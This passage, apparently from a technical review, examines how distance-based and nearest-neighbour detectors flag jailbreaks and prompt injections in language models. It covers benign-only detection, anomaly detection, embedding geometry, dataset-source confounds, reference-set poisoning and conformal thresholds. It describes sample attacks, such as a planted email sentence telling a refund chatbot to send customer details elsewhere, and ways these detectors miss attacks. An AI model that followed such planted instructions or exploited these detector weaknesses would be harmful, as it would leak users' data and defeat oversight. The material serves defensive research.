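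A single vector for thousands of tokens can dilute the signal from a harmful passage, so scoring in steps helps. The detector scores the activation at every 256th token and averages the two highest scores. The model already computes these activations, so this takes no extra pass. But scoring in steps made detection of unsupported answers worse, because the answer comes at the end and earlier activations can't reflect it. On that task, no set-up exceeded an AUROC of 0.61 on inputs longer than 1,000 tokens.

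Combining the two scores never beat text embeddings alone on these long Aegis prompts. With the original bank, the combination did worse, so an operator should test each score separately before combining them.

### Distance from benign activations alone

SALLIE, RCS-KCD and kNNGuard all need labelled examples of what they should block. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that activations can reveal jailbreaks without such examples. Its detector, MTK, ranks an input's nearest benign neighbours at each layer and represents the input as a sequence of ranks. An outlier detector trained only on benign sequences then flags unusual ones. The idea is that an ordinary prompt stays surrounded by other ordinary prompts as it passes through the model, while a jailbreak follows a different path.

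On Llama 2 7B, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.94 over ten kinds of attack, with little variation between them. It caught 95% of attacks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that sound malicious. The 2% rate suggests that MTK doesn't react only to alarming words. But MTK uses changes in rank across layers, so its results don't show how well plain nearest-neighbour distance would work.

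The other evidence comes from mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for signs that a model is producing an answer in an unusual way. Researchers have studied it with "quirky" models, trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fitted a detector to easy Alice questions and tested whether it could tell hard Bob questions from hard Alice ones. The detector applied Mahalanobis distance to the outputs of small classifiers trained on each layer.

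Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were just recognising the two names. They replaced each name with a group of 16 names and used different names for the reference and test questions, which made detection harder on most tasks. They also applied the local outlier factor, a density-based score, to the activations. Its average AUROC was 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B, slightly better than the 0.82 and 0.74 for Mahalanobis distance.

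The results varied greatly by task. On addition, the local outlier factor separated the two kinds of question perfectly in Llama. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, the detectors averaged about 0.5 in both models, even though the models had learned the faulty rule. On questions about city populations, they averaged 0.91 in Mistral and 0.49 in Llama. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all the models and tasks.

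Changing the distance formula would probably not have fixed this. Results from the local outlier factor and Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so the two methods mostly succeeded and failed together. The anomalies were also very different from attacks, since a Bob question is an ordinary question with a different name attached.

These studies provide little evidence that a benign-only detector can catch attacks. MTK performs well on jailbreaks but uses a more elaborate score, and the results on quirky models are inconsistent and concern anomalies that aren't attacks. None of the studies tested plain k-NN distance from benign activations on jailbreaks or prompt injections. Input length is one likely problem. In Ronchetti's measurements of one model, the average distance to the nearest short examples rose from 0.71 to 0.87 as inputs got longer, so a detector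 with only short benign examples might flag long prompts for their length alone.

The missing experiment would be easy to run because Azov and colleagues have already computed activations for about 45,000 benign inputs in each of three models, along with a test set of attacks. They could leave out the malicious reference examples, score each test input by its distance to the k-th nearest benign one, and compare the results with SALLIE's.

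## Why a large distance does not mean harm

A benign-only detector measures how unusual an input is, but the operator wants to know whether it is harmful. Many harmless inputs are unusual, and some attacks look ordinary. Distance also reflects a text's source and style, so a detector can do well on a benchmark without recognising harm.

### Four kinds of input

Consider a chatbot that handles refunds for an online shop, with past messages from English-speaking customers as its reference set.

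| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Looks usual | A customer asks when a refund will arrive | A forwarded order email contains a polite sentence telling the chatbot to send the customer's details to another address |
| Looks unusual | A customer writes in Welsh, or pastes in a customs form that nobody has sent before | A user wraps a dangerous request in a long role-play full of odd symbols |

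A benign-only detector passes the top row and flags the bottom row. It therefore flags the Welsh customer's message along with the role-play attack, and it misses the planted sentence in the email. Moving the threshold changes how unusual an input must be to raise an alarm, but it can't separate the harmless inputs from the harmful ones within a row.

It may not be possible to tell from the text alone whether an input is a prompt injection. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives an example from the InjecAgent collection, in which a request to email the user's Google search history to a named person is hidden in the product details that a shopping tool returns.

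T3's central assumption is that attacks must fall outside the typical set, which means that few attacks look like usual inputs. Its weak results on XSTest, where the unsafe questions are worded like safe ones, suggest that whether this holds depends heavily on the kind of attack.

### Distance and being out of distribution

The table is based on the assumption that a detector can at least separate usual inputs from unusual ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that distance is unreliable even for that. They studied detectors built on image classifiers. These detectors typically take an image's features from the layer before the classifier's output and test whether they are far from those of the training images. But an image's features can be far from those of the training images even when it comes from the same distribution,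 or close when it comes from a different one.

In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish cats, airplanes and trucks was shown dogs. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Li and colleagues wanted to know how much of the error any detector could avoid, so they trained a linear classifier, which they call the Oracle, on the features of both ordinary and unusual images. A real detector has no unusual images to train on. Even the Oracle made mistakes on difficult datasets, and they call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible, because no scoring rule can recover a difference that the features don't contain. The shortfall is only an estimate of the irreducible error, since a non-linear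 classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

A second source of error is that most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of unusual image. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis to ordinary and unusual images together and kept the number of components that worked best. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average and closed almost the whole gap to the Oracle for the two vision transformers they tested. But an operator needs examples of what the detector should find to choose these components, and components that help on one dataset can hurt on another. The 32 components computed with one set of unfamiliar objects made the detector worse at finding textures and wildlife photographs.

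The argument also applies to density, which k-NN distance estimates. The chance that an input x is unusual depends on the ratio

p(x | unusual) / p(x | ordinary),

and a benign-only detector estimates only the bottom half. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature. Ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unusual ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary inputs scores each input by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking inputs by the feature's value gives 0.92, because it doesn't penalise ordinary inputs at −2, where unusual ones almost never fall. To use the better rule, however, the operator has to know which side the unusual inputs are on. If they were packed tightly around 0 instead, distance would rank them as more ordinary than the ordinary inputs.

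### Why the proposed repairs fall short

Li and colleagues tested several popular repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Combine distance with the classifier's uncertainty | Some gains, but none that held across models and datasets |
| Train the classifier to be uncertain about sample outliers | Detection of most new classes improved, but accuracy on altered versions of ordinary images fell by more than 10% |
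| Add an "anything else" class | With cups and skyscrapers as the training examples, it worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice |
| Measure the model's uncertainty about its own parameters | Detection got worse as the amount of ordinary training data grew |
| Fit a better density model | A better fit to ordinary images often did not improve detection, and sometimes made it worse |
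| Use a larger model and more data | Errors shrank slowly, and the largest model still had more than 5% irreducible error on a difficult dataset |

The "anything else" class has the same limitation as a bank of known attacks, because both work best on inputs similar to their training or stored examples.

The dog experiment is the least relevant to text, because a general text encoder learns from far more varied material than three classes of photograph. Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining usually helps. DINOv2, which learned from internet-scale data without class labels, is the closest equivalent among their image models. It had the 5% error in the last row, so broad training reduces the problem without removing it. Text encoders aren't normally trained to separate harmful from harmless intent either, and some attacks may differ from ordinary prompts in ways that barely affect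 the vector.

Irrelevant features are at least as much of a problem for text. A prompt's vector reflects its topic, language and style, and an operator without recorded attacks cannot know which directions to ignore. The density argument applies to any encoder.

There is less direct evidence for text. Li and colleagues ran one language experiment, using a BART model that classifies how two sentences relate. A threshold that let through 95% of ordinary examples also let through more than 92% of the examples from two other datasets. But the experiment tested the model's uncertainty rather than distance.

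Even a detector that solved all of these problems would still flag the Welsh customer, who really is out of distribution.

### Distances become similar in many dimensions

Text embeddings usually contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and distance behaves unintuitively in spaces that large. If two random vectors have m independent coordinates, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the squared difference in each coordinate has mean μ = 2 and standard deviation σ ≈ 2.83. In *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, Lopez Fune (2026) shows that the distance between such vectors has a mean of approximately √(mμ), which grows with m, and a standard deviation of approximately σ / (2√μ), which does not depend on m.

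| Dimensions | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 32 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 12.5% |
| 1,024 | 45.3 | 1.0 | 2.2% |

In 1,024 dimensions, almost all pairs of random vectors are about equally far apart. Among 10,000 random reference vectors, the farthest from a new input would typically be only about 16% farther away than the nearest.

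Lopez Fune's experiments use synthetic data, which is less structured than real embeddings. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) notes that real embeddings often vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. But it also reports that approximate nearest-neighbour search already loses accuracy at 32 dimensions, which is within the range measured for real embeddings.

Ganguly and colleagues looked for this effect in the 1,024-dimensional embeddings of 10,000 safe prompts from Alpaca. They measured each embedding's distance from the mean of all the embeddings and found that 90% lay in a thin shell around it. The distances closely followed the distribution expected for 1,024 independent coordinates with equal spread. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the average distance is 32, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and 90% of distances fall between 30.8 and 33.2.

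The close fit is weaker evidence than it may seem, because this distribution is almost a plain bell curve. If the coordinates were independent with equal spread, Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance would rank prompts identically. Yet when Ganguly and colleagues used distance from the mean to separate 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones, Euclidean distance had an AUROC of 0.733 and Mahalanobis distance had 0.944. Adjusting for unequal spread clearly helped there, but it helped less in their benchmark tests, where the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance never exceeded 0.73.

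The idealised shell still helps explain what makes a distance large. Suppose one prompt differs from the average safe prompt by five standard deviations in a single direction and is otherwise typical. Its distance from the mean is about √(1,024 + 25) = 32.4, well inside the shell. Another prompt differs by half a standard deviation in every coordinate. Its distance is about √(1,024 × 1.25) = 35.8, more than five standard deviations above the average distance.

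A plain distance responds more strongly to many small differences than to one large difference. It is plausible that a change of language, format or writing style shifts many coordinates a little while harmful intent shows up in only a few directions, in which case distance would mostly measure style.

### Vectors can crowd into a narrow cone

Many language models produce vectors that point in roughly the same direction, which is called anisotropy. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of invoice texts. It was 0.3 to 0.5 with SBERT, an encoder trained to compare sentences, and extremely high with DeBERTa, a language model used without further training. Anisotropy reduces the distance between unrelated vectors. Vectors of length 1 are 1.41 apart at right angles, but 1.10 apart at a similarity of 0.4 and 0.45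 apart at 0.9.

Crowding is a bigger problem when a few coordinates vary much more than the rest. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and 99 others have a standard deviation of 1. Between two random vectors, the first coordinate contributes an average of 200 to the squared distance, and the other 99 together contribute an average of 198. If the first coordinate tracks the length of a text, about half of the squared distance comes from differences in length, on average.

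Parupudi (2026) tested 19 encoders for this problem in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, and called an encoder crowded if one coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. Nine were crowded. The other ten were well spread and included most of the encoders trained to compare texts, though E5-Mistral was crowded despite such training.

On the well-spread encoders, no other simple measure beat cosine similarity by a useful margin at matching human labels of sentence similarity. On the crowded encoders, comparing the rank order of the coordinates instead raised the correlation with those labels by 0.053. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine similarity regained most of the performance it had lost.

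This is mostly reassuring for an operator with a modern text encoder. But variance measures spread around the mean, so an encoder can count as well spread even if all its vectors share a large common component. The plain language models in the test, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, were nearly all crowded, which matters more for detectors that use activations. kNNGuard rescales every dimension, which should help. Removing dominant directions is riskier, because they may also contain information about attacks.

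### A few points become everyone's neighbours

In high-dimensional data, a few stored examples, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of many inputs. Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data. Suppose the stored examples are vectors of length 1 with an average cosine similarity of 0.4, so that two of them are typically 1.10 apart. Their mean direction has an average cosine similarity of √0.4 ≈ 0.63 to them, so a unit vector in that direction is only about 0.86 from a typical example, closer than two examples typically are to each other.

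A hub in a benign-only reference set can make an unusual input look ordinary by giving it a near neighbour. In a labelled set, a malicious hub can cause many harmless inputs to be flagged. A new prompt that falls near the centre also gets a low distance, whatever it asks for. Short, generic requests may fall there, which could partly explain why plain k-NN placed AdvBench's harmful prompts closer to the reference set than safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues did not test this explanation.

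*GICDM* (2026) measured hubs in several current image encoders and found the smallest effect in DINOv2 on ImageNet. When the five nearest neighbours of each image were listed, an image appeared on five lists on average, but the 1% that appeared most often were on more than 20 each, and 10% were on none. Without hubs, the top 1% would appear on slightly more than 10 lists each, and fewer than 1% of images would appear on none.

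There is less evidence about hubs among prompts. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) cites several studies of hubs in word and text embeddings. According to *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026), the text embeddings of current models still concentrate around an average token. An operator can check a reference set for hubs by counting how often each stored example appears among the neighbours of ordinary prompts.

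*Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) describes two kinds of correction, centring and scaling. Centring removes the component that the vectors share. Scaling adjusts each distance for how close the stored example is to inputs in general, and it has worked better than centring in searches that match text with images. T3's reference balls have an effect similar to scaling, because an example near the centre has close neighbours and so a small ball.

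### How a detector can profit from source and style

Distance also reflects where a text came from. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) cites evidence that a document's source affects similarity and clustering, and that search systems favour machine-written text over comparable human writing. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) recommends removing the parts of an embedding that predict source or language. This method requires labels for every document, and it did not improve search among news articles from dozens of sources, many of which had only a few articles.

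Most tests of prompt detectors take their harmless prompts and their attacks from different sources, so a detector that recognised only the source would score very well. In Ganguly and colleagues' main tests, for example, the safe prompts come from the same collections as the reference set, and the harmful ones come from separate benchmarks.

Fomin measured how much this matters for trained classifiers. The benchmark combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. After Fomin merged two that share a system prompt, six datasets contained only attacks, five contained only harmless prompts, and six contained both. In the 11 single-class datasets, any feature that identifies the dataset also reveals whether a prompt is an attack.

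A linear classifier on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. When Fomin instead tested on each dataset after training only on the others, the AUROC dropped to 0.912. For three other models, from two further families, it dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Another classifier used the same activations to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Its accuracy was 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as many mostly inactive features.

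An attack classifier can flag harmless inputs more often when they are unlike its training data. When the training data included other business emails from the Enron collection, the classifier flagged 0.8% of the harmless Enron emails it was tested on. When Fomin held Enron out, leaving the classifier with no examples of that kind of document, it flagged 17.4%.

Holding out a dataset can also remove the only examples of a type of attack, so the overall drop doesn't measure only reliance on source. Fomin doesn't claim that it does, since deleting 14 features that seemed specific to particular datasets changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points. Single-class datasets don't explain the drop either, because it was 12.5 points on the mixed datasets, excluding one in which 95% of the prompts were attacks.

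Removing information about the source dataset from the activations didn't work. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points on average. Detection of one set of email injections rose by 21 points, but detection of InjecAgent attacks fell by 34 points. Removing random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify the source also seem to carry information about attacks.

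Fomin also tested a training-free detector that compares an input's Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the harmless examples with its distance from the centre of the malicious ones. The table shows how this detector and the linear classifier performed on held-out datasets.

| Measure | Distance to centres | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.0% | 81.8% |
| Enron emails flagged | 7.3% | 17.4% |
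| AdvBench attacks caught | 94.4% | 90.8% |
| HarmBench attacks caught | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| LLMail email injections caught | 34.0% | 71.4% |

The distance detector raised fewer false alarms, but it missed two-thirds of the email injections. This fits the idea that a planted instruction barely changes the vector of an otherwise ordinary email.

A benign-only detector has no attack examples, so it can't learn that a particular dataset is malicious. It can still benefit from differences in source if its reference set and harmless test prompts come from the same source. Fomin found an average similarity of 0.635 between text embeddings from the same dataset and 0.545 between those from different datasets. If these are cosine similarities, they correspond to distances of about 0.85 and 0.95. A prompt from a new dataset therefore tends to be farther from the reference set, whether or not it is an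 attack.

### What a matched test would look like

Imagine a detector that flags 95% of prompts in an unfamiliar style and 5% of those in a familiar one, and takes no account of harm. Its results depend entirely on the design of the test:

| Test | Harmless prompts | Attacks | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical benchmark | All in a familiar style | All in an unfamiliar style | 95% | 5% |
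| Matched test | Half in each style | Half in each style | 50% | 50% |

In a matched test, every attack has a harmless counterpart with the same source, language, format and approximate length. For prompt injection, the pair could be an email with a planted instruction and the same email with a harmless sentence in its place. For jailbreaks, it could be two role-play prompts, one asking for a weapon and the other for a recipe. The operator would calculate the AUROC separately for familiar and unfamiliar styles, because a pooled AUROC could hide the detector's failure on one of them.

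The earlier comparison of held-out ordinary prompts with harmless text from unrelated sources is a simpler check that needs no attacks. If the detector's AUROC in that comparison is as high as its AUROC for attacks, its success on attacks is not evidence that it detects harm.

Fomin's six mixed datasets provide a partly matched test, because each draws its attacks and harmless prompts from one collection. On datasets left out of its training, the linear classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables, to 0.994 on Safe-Guard. Alanova and colleagues' bank of known attacks also did best on Safe-Guard, so Safe-Guard's attacks may be easy to recognise. Ganguly and colleagues' HH-RLHF test is matched much more closely, but its labels do not reliably indicate harm.

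### Why flows are easier

Network operators face the same four kinds of input, but they have more control over what the distance measures. They can choose columns with known meanings, or train an encoder so that harmless changes barely move the vector, as Fu and colleagues did for lost and delayed packets. With a general text encoder, harmless changes tend to move the vector more, because training makes the encoder sensitive to topic, and topics vary constantly among harmless prompts.

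For prompt injection, the equivalent of IDSMorph's graph of clients and services would be a record of whether a sentence came from the user or a web page. The sentence's embedding doesn't contain that information.

A narrow service such as the refund chatbot comes closest to the conditions that make flows easy to model, because its ordinary messages are similar. Its operator may also be happy to reject a request for a poem or a physics lesson, even if it is harmless, so an alarm for unusual input is useful in itself. The operator of a general-purpose assistant can't reject requests just because they are unfamiliar, since answering them is part of the service.

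## Building the reference set, setting the threshold and paying the cost

An operator who wants to run a nearest-neighbour detector needs two separate collections of ordinary inputs: a reference set for scoring new inputs and a calibration set for choosing the threshold. Both have to resemble the service's real traffic, and they go out of date. Maintaining them is usually harder than paying for the computation.

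### Which examples to store

Public collections of harmless prompts are the easiest to obtain, and T3 uses them. Ganguly and colleagues argue that one general English set also works for specialised services. With such a set, T3 separated prompts that broke rules on code or human resources from safe prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. But as in their main tests, the safe prompts came from the same collections as the reference set, so the result doesn't show how often T3 would flag harmless questions to a coding assistant.

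Separate sets avoid this problem because each contains one application's own ordinary inputs. IDSMorph's F1 fell by almost 30 points when a single region replaced its separate regions. But each separate set starts out smaller. A set for each user would be narrower still, but new users have no history, and an attacker's past prompts would count as ordinary use.

With 500 safe prompts, the version of T3 with a one-class SVM already had a high AUROC on most benchmarks, and performance levelled off at around 1,000. But these averages depend mainly on common kinds of prompt. Suppose one harmless request in 1,000 is about gift cards. If the detector uses the distance to the fifth-nearest example, the reference set should contain at least five gift-card requests to compare a new one with. A random set of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none. A set of 10,000 contains ten on average,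 and the chance of fewer than five is about 3%. The operator can also add at least five examples of every known kind of request by hand.

The choice of examples affects which attacks a detector catches, too. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied this with MTK, the detector that follows an input's neighbour ranks through a model's layers. The released version stores 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer it computes

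(k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + mₖ)/k,

where mⱼ is the number of malicious examples closer to the input than its j-th nearest benign example. With k = 3, the result is 2 if no malicious example is closer than the three benign ones, and 4 if two malicious examples are closer than all three. MTK therefore depends on recorded attacks, so its success on jailbreaks is not evidence that a benign-only reference set would be enough.

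When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the malicious examples and reset the threshold, detection of individual attack types changed substantially, and could improve for one type while getting worse for others.

### What stored prompts can reveal

Real prompts are the best guide to ordinary use, but they can contain names, medical details and company secrets. Storing only the embeddings does not fully protect this information, because the text can sometimes be recovered from them. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters from their embeddings. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces. Longer prompts may be harder to recover in full, but even a partial reconstruction could reveal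 something private.

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) lists several ways for an attacker to get the vectors, including breaking into the database, working at the storage provider, and intercepting them in transit. Elaasar and Lopes recommend controlling access to stored embeddings the way an operator would control access to the text.

A common defence is to add random noise to the stored vectors. Suppose the operator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of a vector's 1,024 coordinates. This adds about 0.10 to the vector's squared distance from any new prompt, so a neighbour at a distance of 0.32 moves to about 0.45. Because the increase is nearly the same for every stored vector, the nearest neighbours mostly stay the same and the operator only has to raise the threshold. But noise this mild probably leaves much of the text recoverable, and *Denoising-Aware Inversion* describes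 an attack that learns to remove the noise and reconstruct the text at the same time.

Another defence multiplies every vector by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by normalising the vectors, which is also the first step in many detectors.

Nearest-neighbour detectors have one privacy advantage over trained classifiers. If a user asks the operator to delete a prompt, the operator can remove its vector and recompute the threshold without retraining anything. However, analysts often want to see the stored text to understand an alarm, which gives operators a reason to keep the most sensitive material.

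### When attacks get into the reference set

An operator who builds a reference set from real traffic will probably include some attacks by mistake. Bershtman and Cohen designed ZEN, a training-free detector for tabular data, for this situation. It uses k-NN distance on embeddings from a frozen model called TabPFN. The table shows ZEN's average AUROC on 47 datasets, first with no anomalies in the reference set and then with about 12% anomalies.

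| Detector | Clean reference | Contaminated reference |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN on the raw columns | 0.851 | 0.739 |
| k-NN on plain frozen embeddings | 0.842 | 0.741 |
| Isolation forest | 0.796 | 0.764 |
| ZEN | 0.852 | 0.797 |

Frozen embeddings alone gave no protection. ZEN's largest gain, 0.028, came from giving less weight to isolated reference examples, which stops an attack from looking ordinary because it is next to an isolated stored attack. ZEN measures how far each example is from its own neighbours and standardises the result, so that 0 is average and higher values mean more isolated. It then divides every distance to an example with isolation a by the weight exp(−a/2). If a is 1, the weight is 0.61, and a distance of 0.40 becomes 0.66.

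Deleting the isolated examples would be simpler but wasteful. Among the 5% of reference examples that ZEN rated least reliable, only 31% were anomalies, so deleting them would have removed more than two normal examples for every anomaly.

The weighting lowered ZEN's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.845 on clean reference sets, so Bershtman and Cohen switched it off for the clean results in the table. An operator usually doesn't know whether the reference set is clean. In a separate test on eight datasets, Bershtman and Cohen added known numbers of anomalies to a clean set and kept the test examples the same. Weighting raised the AUROC by 0.001 when 2% of the reference set was anomalous and by 0.020 when 20% was.

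Even a few anomalies in the reference set can ruin detection if they resemble each other. On a network dataset called http, k-NN on the raw columns fell from 0.999 to 0.016, which means the detector scored almost every anomaly as more ordinary than almost every normal example. The 10,000 rows used contained only 39 anomalies, about 27 of them in the reference set. The detector averaged the distances to the 20 nearest examples, so 27 similar anomalies were probably enough to supply all 20 neighbours for any other anomaly. ZEN scored 0.994 on the same data, but it used 50 neighbours, so the larger k may have helped as much as the weights did.

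An attacker may also contaminate the set on purpose. If the operator adds accepted prompts automatically, the attacker could submit 51 near-copies of one prompt. Each copy would have 50 close neighbours, and ZEN's formula would give the copies more weight than ordinary examples because they are less isolated than average. Bershtman and Cohen did not test planted examples. Removing near-duplicates and limiting how many examples any one account can contribute would make this attack harder.

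### When ordinary use changes

A clean reference set still goes out of date. Suppose the detector on a shop's chatbot has a false positive rate of 1%, and the shop starts selling gift cards. If 3% of harmless messages are now about gift cards and the detector flags them all, the false positive rate rises to about 4%. Launching in a new country can have the same effect, because customers may write in a new language.

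New tools are a particular problem for agents, which are language models that call software such as calendars and payment systems. A prompt-injection detector has to screen the output of these tools, which looks little like ordinary prose. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 prompt-injection detectors on tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two simulated environments for agents. Liu reran the correct tool calls for each task with no attacks present to get outputs that were certain to be harmless.

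The detectors' false positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the harmless outputs from AgentDojo and 66.9% of those from τ-bench. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had changed. PIGuard also flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks, because one false alarm is enough to stop a task.

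Formatting alone caused many of these alarms. AgentDojo presents records in YAML, a plain-text format that puts a field name before each value. When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and PIGuard still caught almost three-quarters of the injections. A third detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of a text. Changing that label from "other" to "tool result" cut Sheltron's false positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%.

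These detectors are trained classifiers, so the figures don't carry over directly to nearest-neighbour distance. But field names and brackets also change an embedding, and a reference set of chat messages contains nothing similar. The operator can easily add suitable examples with Liu's method, by running known-good tool calls in a test environment and storing the results in exactly the format that the detector will receive.

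Simple ways of automatically updating the reference set to keep up with these changes don't work. If the operator adds only prompts that pass, the gift-card messages are never added, because the detector flags them. If the operator adds every prompt, attacks are added too, and each one helps similar attacks pass. It is safer to have people review a random sample of the flagged prompts and add the harmless ones. The operator can also keep dated copies of the reference set and restore an earlier one after discovering an attack.

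Each update to the reference set calls for a new threshold, because adding examples can shorten an input's distance to its nearest neighbour but never lengthen it. At a fixed threshold, a growing bank of known attacks therefore flags more inputs, and a growing benign-only set lets more through, including attacks.

### From distances to a false alarm rate

Conformal inference, a family of statistical methods, turns the scores of held-out ordinary inputs into a threshold rule with a guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain how it works for outlier detection. For a detector whose high scores mean unusual inputs, the operator compares the new score with n calibration scores and computes

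p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 99 calibration prompts score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/100, or 0.05. The operator raises an alarm whenever p is at or below a chosen level, such as 0.01.

The guarantee requires the calibration inputs and the new benign input to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new input's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The chance of a false alarm at level 0.01 is therefore at most 1% with any encoder, even if the detector is poor. The guarantee does not cover how many attacks the detector will catch.

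The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), when no calibration score is as high as the new one. This sets a minimum size for the calibration set:

| Alarm level | Calibration examples needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 |

With 9,998 examples, p can never be as low as 0.01%, so the detector would never raise an alarm at that level.

Even 9,999 calibration examples are a bare minimum. Bates and colleagues stress that the guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, while an operator has only one. At the 0.01% level with 9,999 examples, the threshold is the highest calibration score, which varies a lot from one calibration set to another. About one operator in seven would have a false positive rate more than twice the target. With 99,999 examples, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and only about one operator in 200 would have a rate that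 high.

The scoring rule also must not adapt to the calibration inputs or the new ones, according to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026). Plain k-NN distance with a fixed reference set meets this condition, but T3's recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the batch, so the simple guarantee doesn't cover T3 as Ganguly and colleagues tested it.

Duplicates can break exchangeability without anyone noticing. Bershtman and Cohen found that the official code for their benchmark copied rows in the 12 smallest datasets before splitting them into reference and test sets. On average, 88.5% of the test rows in the contaminated version had an identical copy in the reference set, so their nearest-neighbour distance was zero. If calibration prompts were duplicated in the reference set in the same way, their scores and the threshold would be too low. Natural repetition, such as many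 customers sending the same message, does no harm as long as new traffic contains repeats just as often.

Prompts from public collections are a poor substitute for real users' prompts when setting the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for a 5% false positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. On harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users, the false positive rate was 11.6% with Llama 3, 23.6% with Llama 2, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral. A classifier trained on Llama 2's activations also exceeded the target, at 19.8%. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate closer to 5%, but at that threshold the detectors missed many attacks of certain types, including some types for which the AUROC was high.

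If the mix of inputs changes in a known way, the operator can weight the calibration scores to match. Suppose Spanish prompts grow from 10% to 30% of traffic. Each Spanish calibration score should then count three times as much, and each of the others about 0.78 times as much. Reweighting can't help with a language that is missing from the calibration set. A change of model also calls for recalibration. Azov and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each model while keeping SALLIE's other settings the same.

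*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) adapts conformal p-values to jailbreaks whose source changes over time. Its detector, Persist-3, compares a moving window of inputs, rather than a single input, with each known source. After a switch to a new source, the older inputs stop affecting the detector's decisions within a fixed number of steps. A new source is harder to detect if it closely resembles a known one.

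According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), attacks in the calibration set usually cause missed attacks rather than false alarms, because their high scores push the threshold up. Deleting every high-scoring example can be worse. Suppose the operator has 99,999 examples, all benign, and deletes the top 1% as suspected attacks. The highest remaining scores are then near the 99th percentile of benign scores, so the false positive rate is about 1%, a hundred times the intended 0.01%. The paper's method is to have people label a small number of suspicious examples, such as 50, and remove only the real outliers.

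### Memory, search and serving

A reference set of text embeddings needs little storage. A million embeddings of 1,024 numbers, at four bytes per number, take up 4.1 GB. Rounding each number to one byte reduces this to about 1 GB. Activations need far more space if the detector stores several layers. Sixteen layers of 2,560 numbers take up 40 times as much space as one text embedding, or 164 GB for a million examples.

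An exact search compares the new vector with every stored one, which takes about a billion multiplications for a million vectors. Moving the data from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. A server that reads 100 GB per second needs about 41 milliseconds to read 4.1 GB of vectors, but it can score a whole batch of prompts in one pass.

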